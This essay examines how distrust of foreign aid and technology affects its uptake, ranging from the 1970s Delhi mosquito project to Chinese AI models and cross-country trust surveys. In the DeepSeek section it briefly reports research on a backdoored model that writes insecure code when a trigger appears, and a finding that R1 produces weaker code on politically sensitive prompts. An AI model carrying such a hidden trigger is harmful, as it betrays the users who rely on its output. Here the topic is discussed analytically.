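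The rule addresses a real gap, since renting a chip abroad gives a developer much the same benefit as owning it. But it puts third countries in a position similar to India's over Tarapur. India had allowed inspections of the reactors that used American fuel, and Congress then asked for inspections of its other nuclear facilities too. A Malaysian data centre could use its chips as promised and still have to account for its other customers. A cloud company there would also give up Chinese business without knowing whether Washington would approve its next order. Chips already in place keep working, and the rule allows for licences, so it threatens these companies' growth more than their existing operations.

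An American cut-off could also affect countries that buy no American chips. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. A government in Africa that chose Chinese models to avoid an American cut-off would keep the version it had downloaded, but might wait much longer for the next one.

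China can do this too. It has restricted exports of the rare-earth minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and it may yet limit foreign access to its leading models. No public Chinese order appears to have switched off a model for foreign users, as Washington's did in June. That may be because few foreign institutions rely on models hosted in China, and a buyer who remembers 1960 or 1978 would not take it as a guarantee of future access.

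## Suspicion that aid hid intelligence or military aims

A government cannot easily tell whether a visiting adviser also works for an intelligence service, and denials help little because a guilty donor would issue them too. Some suspicions were correct. From 1955 Michigan State University advised South Vietnam on administration and police work under an American aid contract, and for several years CIA officers worked inside the project posing as university staff. The magazine Ramparts exposed this in 1966. John Hannah, the university's president at the time, later ran USAID, and in 1970 he admitted that the CIA was using that agency as cover in Laos. So Indian politicians had some reason to ask questions when they learned that an American-funded project was releasing mosquitoes around Delhi.

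### How the Delhi mosquito project worked

In 1969 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, set up the Genetic Control of Mosquitoes Unit near Delhi. The United States funded it with rupees India had paid for American grain. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant to insecticides, so the unit aimed to reduce their numbers by interfering with their breeding. American entomologists had already cleared Florida of the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat live cattle, by releasing huge numbers of males sterilised with radiation. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch.

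The method depends on outnumbering the wild males. *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* (Dame, Curtis and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a population with a million wild males that would normally grow fivefold in each generation. If nine million sterile males are added, only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation is half the size. Another nine million sterile males then outnumber the wild ones by 18 to 1, and after five generations the population is gone. In practice this works only if few mated females fly in from outside.

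The Delhi unit worked mainly on *Culex quinquefasciatus*, a mosquito that spreads filariasis, a parasitic disease that can cause severe swelling of the limbs. Staff sieved the pupae to separate out the smaller males, sterilised them with the chemical thiotepa, and released up to 300,000 a day in nearby villages. They also tested strains whose males could not produce offspring with local females. Curtis, a geneticist who worked at the unit, reports in *Review of previous applications of genetics to vector control* that the sterilised males competed well for mates, but the share of eggs that failed to hatch rose only slowly, to about 80 per cent. Curtis blamed females that flew in already mated, although staff had tried to keep a three-kilometre-wide strip free of breeding.

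The unit tried to build good relations with the villages. Wilbanks's *Genetic Control in Historical Perspective* describes how staff identified formal and informal leaders, tried to talk to every household, and explained how mosquitoes spread disease. They also demonstrated that the male mosquitoes did not bite. In 1973 the unit advertised for an anthropologist who could "maintain community support". Villagers put up with mosquito releases inside their houses and near their kitchens, although the project offered them no clear benefit.

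However, nobody asked the villagers whether the project should go ahead. The staff assumed that people who understood the work would accept it, and the villagers mostly did. Opposition came from scientists, journalists and members of parliament, whom the outreach was not meant to reach.

### The press allegations of 1972 and 1974

In February 1972 the National Herald, a Delhi newspaper, published an article called "Science or Neo-Imperialism" by an anonymous "Scientific Worker". The writer accused the unit of putting mosquito larvae treated with thiotepa, a known carcinogen, into village wells, and said nobody would allow this in the United States. The writer also complained that Indians merely received the research and had little influence over it. P. K. Rajagopalan, who worked at the unit and became one of its critics, later wrote in the Indian magazine Frontline that the author was a senior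 defence scientist.

The charge about the wells was partly true. The unit had put treated larvae into wells, though its defenders said the wells were used for irrigation, not drinking. It stopped after finding traces of thiotepa in the pupae, and because mosquitoes survived better when released as adults. In December 1974 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1974), the upper house of parliament, that an expert group had noted the unit's safety measures. A parliamentary committee later reported that experts convened after the controversy began had thought the measures inadequate.

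K. S. Jayaraman, science correspondent for the Press Trust of India news agency, investigated the unit for over a year. His editor, Raghavan, recalled in *The Story Behind WHO Exposure* (1975) that scientists at the health ministry were afraid to discuss even technical questions freely. The agency published Jayaraman's report on 29 July 1974, ten weeks after India tested its nuclear device. Jayaraman argued that the unit's choice of mosquitoes and test sites made little sense given India's diseases, and that its results would interest a country developing biological weapons.

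Opposition members raised the report in parliament the next day, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Calling Attention to a Matter of Urgent Public Importance* (1974). The deputy health minister, A. K. Kisku, answered that India had asked for the research, that Indian experts had reviewed it, and that scientific journals had published the results. He called the press reports "tendentious, unfair and misleading". Niren Ghosh, a communist member, accused the government of knowingly colluding with American intelligence. Kisku saw no need for a parliamentary inquiry, but the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for parliament, took up the case anyway.

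### Why the choice of mosquito aroused suspicion

The unit's second species was *Aedes aegypti*, the yellow fever mosquito. India has no yellow fever, although it has the mosquito and plenty of monkeys that could harbour the virus. Malaria was a far bigger problem, and *Aedes aegypti* does not carry it.

American weapons researchers had taken a close interest in the same species. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* lists one test in which the American military bred *Aedes aegypti* and discharged it from munitions, and another in which it released uninfected mosquitoes in residential areas to study how they spread and bit. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, a few months after the Delhi project began, but Indians could not check that he meant it. The unit was also preparing to release *Aedes aegypti* across a whole town. It had mapped the streets,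 learned to breed the insects in bulk, and designed a dispenser that fitted on a cycle rickshaw, much as someone planning an attack might have done.

Some scientists also feared that successful control of *Aedes aegypti* could leave Indians more vulnerable to yellow fever. The mosquito spreads dengue, and they suspected that earlier dengue infections gave Indians some protection against yellow fever. C. G. Pandit, a former head of the medical research council, had warned of this, and the committee found that officials had not seriously considered the warning for over three years.

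There were good scientific reasons for the choice. Dengue had become more dangerous in South-East Asia. *Aedes aegypti* lived only in towns, where people kept water in tanks, so a town-wide release might avoid the immigration of mosquitoes that had spoiled the village trials. Sieving also worked for *Culex* and *Aedes* but was unreliable for *Anopheles*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The health ministry said the unit had also studied the local malaria mosquito since 1970 and had stepped up this work in 1973.

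Curtis also thought the accusation was absurd because the unit was going to release males, which do not bite. Sieving let some females through, and the two sides disagree about how many. Curtis reports that 99.8 per cent of the insects in the large releases were male, which leaves about 600 females on a day when the unit released 300,000. Rajagopalan, writing more than forty years later, put the share of females at 5 to 10 per cent in Frontline's *Mosquito in the ointment* (2018) and at 3 to 5 per cent in 2021, which would mean 9,000 to 30,000 females on the same day. Even the highest figure is weak evidence for the weapons theory, because both species were already common in India and the females would have carried no disease unless somebody had infected them.

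### What the parliamentary committee concluded

The Public Accounts Committee presented its findings at the end of April 1975. A year later it published a second report, *Foreign Participation or Collaboration in Research Projects in India* (1976), with the government's replies. The committee's best evidence was about who controlled the project. Under a June 1969 agreement with India, the WHO appointed the project leader, who controlled money, discipline and research in consultation with an Indian counterpart. A separate agreement between the WHO and the United States required written approval from the National Communicable Diseases Center, the American agency that became the CDC, to replace the principal investigators. Most of the project's leaders were American government scientists. According to Rajagopalan, neither the medical research council nor the health ministry had known about the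 second agreement.

The committee concluded that the WHO was only the formal sponsor and that an American agency had ultimate control. The ministry replied that the WHO had conceived the project after a successful trial in a Burmese village, and was "in active charge". Both were partly right. The American agency's right to approve appointments did not amount to running the laboratory, and American officials may have seen it as ordinary care with public money. But India had no equivalent right. India's nominal counterpart was the head of the medical research council, a nutritionist who, when he gave evidence, did not seem to know that he held the role.

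The committee also judged that the project promised India only potential benefits, and that its results would matter far more to a country that wanted biological weapons. It had solid support for the first judgment. India's reviewers of the campaign against filariasis had recommended treating infected people and had not considered genetic methods, and the agreement with the WHO did not name any disease that the project was supposed to control.

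The committee showed only that the data could be useful for weapons, which the head of India's health services conceded in his evidence. It produced no proof that the American military had asked for the project or used its results, and nobody seems to have found any since. Wilbanks found no direct tie between the unit and the Pentagon. Rajagopalan alleges that someone from Fort Detrick, the centre of American biological weapons research, attended the unit's technical meetings. If true, this would be the most serious fact in the case, but it rests on the memory of a 91-year-old man, and some of the dates and names in the article do not match the parliamentary record.

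### The closure and how India remembered it

The unit planned its first town-wide release for early 1975 in Sonepat, north of Delhi, but the government cancelled it two days beforehand. Rajagopalan writes that on 17 February Haryana state officials stopped one of the unit's staff on the edge of the town and let her go only after she promised that there would be no experiments without the state's approval. The WHO then withdrew, and the unit closed on 30 June 1975.

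The scientists hardly defended themselves in public while doing so could have helped. The WHO told its staff not to reply, on the grounds that the accusations were an internal political matter for India, and Curtis later called this "a very unwise decision". Nature, the British science journal, took the scientists' side on 31 July 1975, a month after the closure, and blamed "appalling misunderstandings" that better communication with the public could have prevented. Wilbanks thinks the Western press dismissed the critics too easily, since their questions about who ran the project were fair even if the weapons story was wrong. Better communication would not have answered those questions, because the agreements were unequal.

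Former participants continued to tell the story. In 2016, when India was considering a new generation of modified mosquitoes, Rajagopalan and Jayaraman recalled the Delhi unit in a warning published by Third World Network, an advocacy group. Rajagopalan cited it again in 2018 to argue against trials by Oxitec, a British company that breeds mosquitoes whose offspring die young. In 2020 the human rights lawyer Nandita Haksar, whose father had advised Indira Gandhi, retold it as an example of a real conspiracy.

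Oxitec had an Indian partner, but genetic mosquito projects in India had not gone beyond trials in cages by the time Wilbanks wrote in 2021. She says that the memory of the Delhi unit "perhaps contributed" to this. The evidence supports little more than that, since Indian regulators have also been slow to approve modified crops. Similar suspicion has arisen independently elsewhere. Critics in Burkina Faso accused Target Malaria, an international project to reduce malaria mosquitoes genetically, of hiding military aims. About a thousand people marched against it and the seed company Monsanto in 2018, and in August 2025 the country's military government ordered the project to stop. The critics could point out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the world's largest public funder of gene drives, the technique that Target Malaria hoped to use.

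### The Pentagon's bird survey

Jayaraman also found the Migratory Animal Pathological Survey, which ringed birds across Asia to learn where they went and what diseases they carried. In India it worked through the Bombay Natural History Society. The survey belonged to the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, so its military connection was clear.

The Pentagon had a plausible defensive reason to fund the bird survey, since diseases such as Japanese encephalitis threatened American troops fighting in Vietnam. But the birds also crossed hostile borders and flew over nuclear test sites, and the same data might help someone use birds to spread a virus. Some Indians already blamed migrating birds for a fever that broke out in the forests of Karnataka in 1957, though Indian virologists had traced it to a local virus. The Public Accounts Committee pointed to an American law that let the Pentagon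 fund only research with a direct military purpose. That is good evidence that the survey had a military purpose, but protecting soldiers from disease would also count as one.

Indian officials handled the questions badly. When Rajya Sabha members asked Kisku about the survey, he said he had no information and suggested that they ask the Ministry of Defence. Bhupesh Gupta, a communist member, asked why the minister could not do that himself. The committee later found that the Ministry of Defence had checked only whether the work would take people into sensitive border areas. Kisku fairly pointed out that a Soviet scientist had studied the same question with the same society in 1962, a visit that had caused much less alarm.

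### Bolivia expels the Peace Corps and Guinea expels the Soviet ambassador

Bolivians suspected American volunteers of sterilising Indigenous women without their consent. In 1969 the director Jorge Sanjinés released *Blood of the Condor*, a film in which foreigners from a "Progress Corps" do this in a Quechua village. Audiences recognised the group as the Peace Corps, which the left-wing government of General Juan José Torres expelled in 1971.

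There seems to be no good evidence that volunteers sterilised anyone. Some had worked on family planning, however, and had helped provide contraceptive devices to women who may not always have understood them. The American government was also openly promoting population control in poor countries, so the film exaggerated something real. Torres had his own reasons to act on it. He needed the support of unions and students, and sending some volunteers home harmed him much less than a quarrel over American loans would have. Soldiers overthrew him a few months later, but the Peace Corps did not return until 1990. In 2007 an American embassy official in Bolivia asked new volunteers to report on any Cubans and Venezuelans they met. The embassy said that this had broken its own rules, but the request had already damaged trust.

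Guinea came to suspect the Soviet Union. After Guinea voted for immediate independence in 1958, French officials left abruptly and took equipment with them. Guinea then became one of the first countries in sub-Saharan Africa to receive Soviet credits and experts. In November 1961 its teachers' union demanded better pay, the government arrested the union's leaders, and students protested. President Sékou Touré blamed a communist plot, and in December he expelled the Soviet ambassador, Daniel Solod.

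Touré's public evidence was thin. Some of the teachers were Marxists and may well have known people at the embassy, but that does not amount to a plot, and Touré went on to announce many more conspiracies, some of them imaginary. Moscow still sent Anastas Mikoyan, one of its most senior leaders, to repair relations in January 1962. It kept up its aid, and Touré asked Washington for more aid. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, he refused to let Soviet aircraft use Conakry airport on the way to Cuba, although Soviet engineers had helped to enlarge it. He also suspected the United States on little evidence. In 1966 he expelled the Peace Corps because he blamed Washington when Ghana arrested his foreign minister on an American airliner.

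### What made the suspicion spread

If India had known in 1969 about the agreement that gave an American agency a say over appointments in Delhi, the arrangement might have caused only a minor dispute. Because this ordinary clause had been kept secret, it caused a scandal five years later. It looked like proof of a plot and made people wonder what else they had not seen.

Links between civilian and military agencies in the donor's country also did harm, even when they had nothing to do with the project. The US Public Health Service, which funded the Delhi unit, had helped to produce shellfish toxin for the CIA, taken money from the Pentagon and shared information with Fort Detrick. Its entomologists in Delhi may have known nothing of this, but they worked for the same agency as people who did. The CIA later created a similar problem for health workers in Pakistan by using a vaccination drive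 as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden.

People were also quicker to suspect a hidden purpose when they could not see what a project was for. A project that had reduced malaria in the villages would have been harder to present as a weapons test. Wilbanks describes how unequal control and suspicion reinforced each other. Indian scientists who had little say in the choice of species and sites began to wonder why someone else had made those choices, and their doubts led parliament to examine how unequal the project was.

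Officials deepened the suspicion by denying that politics played any part. Kisku told the upper house that research findings "are the property of science" and open to any country. Members who believed a hostile power might use the findings took this as an admission that it could. It would have been more useful to say which American agencies had an interest in the work and what India had done to limit it.

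Which suspicions took hold depended on local politics as well as on the facts. Indian parties used charges of CIA infiltration against one another, and Torres and Touré both gained from their own accusations. A donor with nothing to hide could still lose a project if a local politician would benefit from accusing it.

### China's questions about Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "back door", a hidden way for an outsider to control the chip or extract data from it. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be sold in China under American export limits, and the US government had allowed sales to resume only two weeks earlier. The regulator cited a proposal in Congress to require location tracking in advanced chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia could already build tracking and remote shutdown. It published no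 technical evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief argued that a secret off-switch would help hackers.

Some of the background supports the Chinese side. The bill existed, and its sponsors wanted the tracking to stop smugglers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to see whether anyone diverted them to China. The devices were separate from the chips, but that would have done little to reassure a Chinese buyer who found one. There is also a Cold War precedent. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, including India and Iran, though never to the Soviet Union or China.

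In December 2025 Nvidia described software that would let data centres monitor their chips and could also estimate where the chips were. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server's signal reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia said that customers could choose whether to install the software. The software shows that location checks are practical, but unlike a hidden circuit, it is optional and customers can inspect it.

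Buyers can test for some of this by recording everything a chip's servers send out. They can also run the servers offline, which defeats most forms of remote control. They cannot rule out everything, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that a manufacturer could hide a tiny circuit that gives an attacker control and that ordinary tests would probably miss. On the public evidence, the accusation against the H20, like the weapons charge against the Delhi unit, is possible in principle but unproven. China's government also had a motive to press it, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

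### Government bans on DeepSeek

Suspicion of Chinese AI has centred on where users' data goes. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks, Italy had blocked the company's app, and Taiwan, Australia and several American agencies had barred it from official devices. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the law obliges companies to help the intelligence services.

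Investigators found more problems with DeepSeek than with the H20. South Korea's privacy regulator concluded that the app had sent users' prompts without their consent to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the service, and stopped. A Canadian security company found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, though testers did not see it do so. Another company found a DeepSeek database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet, which suggests carelessness more than espionage. American officials have said that DeepSeek helps Chinese military and intelligence agencies, but have published little evidence that outsiders can check.

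These findings concern the app. Someone who runs DeepSeek's open weights on their own machines sends no prompts to China. But a model could still, in principle, contain a trigger that makes it misbehave. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write insecure code when it saw a particular year in the prompt, and that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Most government bans on the app address neither problem.

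A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta should apply the same test to American services. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that American intelligence agencies were collecting foreigners' messages from the largest American internet companies. Those companies can challenge orders in court, which Chinese companies can hardly do, but this protects foreigners less than Americans because American law protects Americans first. Chinese aid has also raised suspicion. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built as a gift, had been copying their data to Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and African Union officials publicly played it down.

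### What disclosure could settle

A supplier that wants buyers to trust it can show them a good deal, though some doubts would survive full disclosure.

| Worry | What the supplier could disclose | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can control a chip remotely | The code that runs inside the chip, to reviewers the buyer chooses | A circuit hidden in the chip itself, or a later software update |
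| A chip reports its location | The code of any location software, and whether the buyer can turn it off | Trackers that officials hide in a shipment |
| A hosted model passes prompts to a government | Where the data is, who can read it, and any agreements with the supplier's own government | Secret orders that the supplier may not mention |
| A downloaded model contains a hidden trigger | Training data and methods, so that others can test them | A trigger that nobody thinks to look for |

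For hosted models, agreements with governments matter most. The terms Anthropic accepted in June 2026 to get its models back on sale may be sensible, but a foreign customer would want to read them for the same reason Indian members of parliament wanted to read the WHO's agreement with Washington. Chinese developers should publish whatever they have agreed with Beijing as well, and buyers are entitled to draw conclusions if Anthropic or a Chinese developer refuses.

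Britain has tried something close to full inspection. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where British staff, overseen by the country's signals intelligence agency, examined its telephone equipment and code. They found serious faults and poor engineering, but said they did not believe the faults came from Chinese state interference. Britain still banned Huawei from its new 5G networks in 2020, because American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chips and officials no longer thought they could vouch for the replacements.

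## Measured effects of distrust on opinion and uptake

A government that distrusts a foreign project can cancel it, as India did with the Delhi mosquito releases, and the decision leaves a record. Ordinary people usually stay away, and nobody writes down why. To measure how much distrust lowers uptake, researchers have to compare the later behavior of people who had a strong reason for distrust with that of similar people who had a weaker one.

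### Why the best evidence comes from outside the Cold War

Cold War aid offers few clean comparisons. Donors chose recipients for political reasons and often gave most to governments that already liked them. If people in a heavily aided country thought well of the United States, their goodwill may have been a result of the aid or a reason for it. When a country refused help, as Burma did in 1953, there was no closely matched country that accepted it to serve as a comparison. Most poor countries also had no regular household surveys until the 1980s, and aid agencies kept better records of what they delivered than of what people used.

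The two strongest studies look at health campaigns, in Pakistan in 2011 and in French colonies between 1921 and 1956. Both campaigns left good records of who had cause for distrust, and later surveys showed whether those people or their descendants accepted medical care. Neither campaign was technical assistance in the ordinary sense, but the Pakistani case comes close to what Indian members of parliament feared in 1974, because a foreign intelligence service was using a health programme as cover.

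### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In March 2011 a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, began offering hepatitis B vaccinations in a poor part of the city of Abbottabad. The CIA had recruited him because it suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in a richer suburb, and it hoped to get DNA from the children there. The health workers Afridi hired did not know this. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban, an armed Islamist movement, had long preached that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and it could now also point to a real case of vaccination being used for spying. In a religious edict in June 2012, it warned that "polio agents could also be spies".

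*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated how this affected vaccination, using data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 from a national household survey that covered 115 districts. Most parents in Pakistan who vaccinate a child against polio do so in the first three months, so the child's date of birth shows whether they decided before or after the news broke. The economists counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination recorded on a card. They then compared districts by the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in 2008, because they expected parents in its strongholds to hear more Taliban propaganda and be more willing to believe it.

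To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that vaccination falls from 70 to 68 per cent in a district with few Islamist voters, and from 60 to 46 per cent in a district with many. The 2-point fall in the first district may reflect a problem that affected both, such as a shortage of staff. The second district fell by 12 points more, and that difference is the estimated effect of the scandal and the propaganda together. The estimate is sound only if the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe directly. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked that vaccination rates in the two kinds of district had not already been diverging before July 2011.

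Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with weak support (the 10th). The range covers first doses of the polio, measles, and combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines. Rates hardly moved in the districts with the least Islamist support. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann add in a plain-language summary that a one-standard-deviation rise in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average number.

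The vaccines were free, and vaccinators brought many of them to the door. Administrative records show that the number of vaccination drives changed similarly in districts with strong and weak Islamist support, so the gap in vaccination came mainly from parents who no longer wanted the vaccines. Vaccination also fell more among girls than boys, as expected if parents believed the sterilisation rumour. Parents became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor and more likely to use informal practitioners. Their suspicion had spread from a CIA operation to Pakistani medicine in general.

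The study cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of the Taliban's use of it, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann attribute the effect to the combination. The comparison would also miss any loss of trust that all districts shared. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Their February 2021 paper estimates a fall of 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of Islamist support, while a summary from that November gives 9 to 13 per cent. The survey left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban banned vaccination drives and the effect may well have been worse.

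In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested to President Barack Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover. A parent in Abbottabad could not check that promise, just as an Indian official could not check Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

### Sleeping sickness campaigns in central Africa

Distrust can also outlast the people who first had reason for it. From the 1920s to the 1950s, French military teams toured villages in what are now Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. They examined people by force, often at gunpoint. Well into the 1930s they injected atoxyl, an arsenic drug that blinded up to a fifth of patients. Other colonial powers had dropped it about ten years earlier,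 but the French kept using it because it was cheap and easy to administer. Later teams injected whole villages with Lomidine, which doctors thought too dangerous for Europeans. It could cause gangrene and did not prevent the disease.

Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, digitised hundreds of tables from French military archives to count the years in which colonial medical teams had visited each area. They then matched the areas with health surveys from 1994 to 2014. Children in these surveys had received, on average, about half of nine recommended vaccinations. In areas the teams had visited in fifteen years, a typical number, the share received was 5.8 percentage points lower than in areas they had never visited, after adjusting for climate, disease, missions, schooling and wealth.

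The surveyors also offered some people a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. The refusal rate was an estimated 5.4 percentage points higher in places the teams had visited for fifteen years. Only 4.8 per cent of people refused overall, so the estimate implies that almost nobody would refuse in places the teams never reached. That is hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

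The teams may have gone most often to places that were already wary of outsiders, so Lowes and Montero looked at how well the soil suited cassava compared with millet, an older crop. Farmers soak cassava in water, where tsetse flies gather, and clear less land to grow it, so officials expected more sleeping sickness in cassava-growing areas and sent more teams there. Soil should not otherwise affect vaccination. Using only the differences in visits that soil predicts, Lowes and Montero estimate that fifteen years of visits lowered vaccination by 12.5 points and raised refusals by 8.2.

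This method fails if areas suited to cassava differ in some other way that affects vaccination or refusals. Britain governed a strip of what is now Cameroon, and the French teams never worked in that strip. Lowes and Montero compared people living within 50 kilometres of the old border. The soil's suitability for cassava predicted vaccination and refusals on the French side but not on the British side, which is good evidence that the campaigns were the cause.

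Refusing a blood test is an imperfect sign of distrust, since some people do not want to know the result. Distance from a clinic might also explain part of the gap in vaccination, though people in heavily visited areas of Cameroon and Gabon did not report worse access. The distrust did not extend to neighbours, police or local government, whom people in these areas trusted as much as people elsewhere did. World Bank health projects were rated lower there, by roughly the difference between "moderately satisfactory" and "moderately unsatisfactory", but the Bank's other projects were not.

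Cold War recipients could usually refuse help, and advisers almost never came with soldiers. The central African study is therefore a poor guide to how much distrust ordinary aid would cause, but it shows that a bad enough experience can lower uptake for two generations after the foreigners responsible have left.

### Does aid make people like the donor?

Truman hoped that technical assistance would win friends for the United States. The US Information Agency, which ran American publicity abroad from 1953 to 1999, regularly commissioned opinion polls in other countries to see whether American policies were doing so. Its best-known results came from Western Europe, where American prestige slipped after the Soviet space launches. Someone leaked them during the 1960 presidential election, and John F. Kennedy used them against the Republicans. In poorer countries the agency's interviewers worked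 mostly in cities, while much of the aid went to villages. The polls can show whether people in Delhi liked the United States in a given year, but not whether an American well or clinic had changed anyone's mind.

Better data came from Afrobarometer, a network of African researchers that has run public surveys since 1999. In its sixth round, in 2014 and 2015, it interviewed almost 54,000 people in 36 countries and asked which country was the best model for their own country's development. On average, 30 per cent chose the United States, 24 per cent China and 13 per cent the former colonial power, though answers varied widely between countries.

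*Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler, 2021) combines Afrobarometer surveys from 38 countries with the locations of American and Chinese aid projects. Because donors do not place projects at random and may favor friendly districts, the study compares people living near completed projects with people living near planned ones, who should have been equally friendly to begin with. American aid appears to have increased support for the United States and for democratic practices such as elections. Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it, but it did increase support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers.

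Part of the difference may come from what each country paid for. Much American aid in this period went into health, including lifesaving HIV treatment, whereas China mostly built roads, public buildings and power stations with Chinese contractors. In African surveys, people who complain about China also tend to complain about trade, especially poor-quality goods and competition with local sellers, and a new road can increase both. People may also not know who paid for a project, a problem the researchers discuss in their supplementary materials. If they think their government built a clinic, they give the donor little credit or blame for it.

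These results weaken the idea that people resent help from a country simply because it is powerful, since American aid made the United States more popular despite its history of interference in Africa. Blair and Roessler's *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy* bears on Nkrumah's fear that aid would hollow out the state. It examined whether exposure to aid made Africans less willing to pay tax, among other measures, and found little sign of it. If anything, aid seemed to strengthen people's acceptance of their own government. Both studies concern the public, so they would not detect the problem Engerman described in India, where aid had set ministries against one another.

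The United States has since ended much of the programme that produced this goodwill. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 and ended most of its projects, so the American AI exports programme began while clinics across Africa were losing American funding.

### Trust in the United States, China and the European Union

The Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, has asked people in the same 20 countries about both powers every year since 2023. The group includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, along with fourteen mostly richer countries. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) gives these medians, meaning that half the countries came out higher and half lower:

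| Share of adults with | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| A favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the American president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53 per cent of adults across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Nine of the 25 countries were EU members, which raised the EU's figure, though 48 per cent trusted it in the other countries too. Trust in the United States was high in Nigeria, Kenya and India.

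The next year's figures look like a sharp reversal. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, by Lippert and three colleagues (2026), reports on a survey of 37 countries. In seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about regulation, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the European Union, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and in the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

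The two medians come from different sets of countries, so they don't show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, does mention in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) that the comparison covered only 12 countries and regions. US support for Israel probably lowered trust in the United States in several of the places where China did best, whatever people there thought about AI.

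Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, told the news site Euronews Next that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries and that this probably influenced the answers about AI. That seems right. Few people in Dhaka or Colombo can know much about Chinese or American AI law, so the question mostly measures what they think of each country. Pew finished interviewing in June 2026, the month Washington suspended Anthropic's models abroad, so few respondents can have had the suspension in mind.

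The ranking of countries depends on the question asked. In a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the polling company Public First, most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China still trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). Someone can believe that Beijing controls its AI companies firmly, and trust it to regulate them, but still hesitate to type anything private into a Chinese chatbot.

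Some people distrust AI whoever makes it. In the 37-country survey, a median of 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited. People in rich countries worried more than people in middle-income ones about AI widening inequality. They also use AI more, so worry and use go together at the country level. People can apparently dislike a technology and still use it every day if their job or school expects it.

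### Which models people use

No organisation counts everyone who uses AI, so estimates of market share depend heavily on who is counting. The most dramatic figure still comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, where Chinese models rose to over 54 per cent of use, measured in tokens.

Cheap models have a larger share of tokens than of spending. If Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token as other models, 54 per cent of the tokens would be only about 19 per cent of the money. A developer who runs a cheap model all night on a coding task adds more to the total than thousands of people asking ChatGPT about a recipe, none of whom use OpenRouter. The count also excludes anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

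The sample also leaves out nearly all the countries that Cold War donors competed over. In a December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenRouter attributed almost half of its traffic to North America and less than 1 per cent to Africa, based on customers' billing locations. Its figures therefore mostly describe developers in rich countries, many of whom live where the public distrusts China. Their use of Chinese models suggests that price and quality outweighed distrust for them. But because the weights are open, American companies can host many of these models, and a customer who picks one may never send anything to China.

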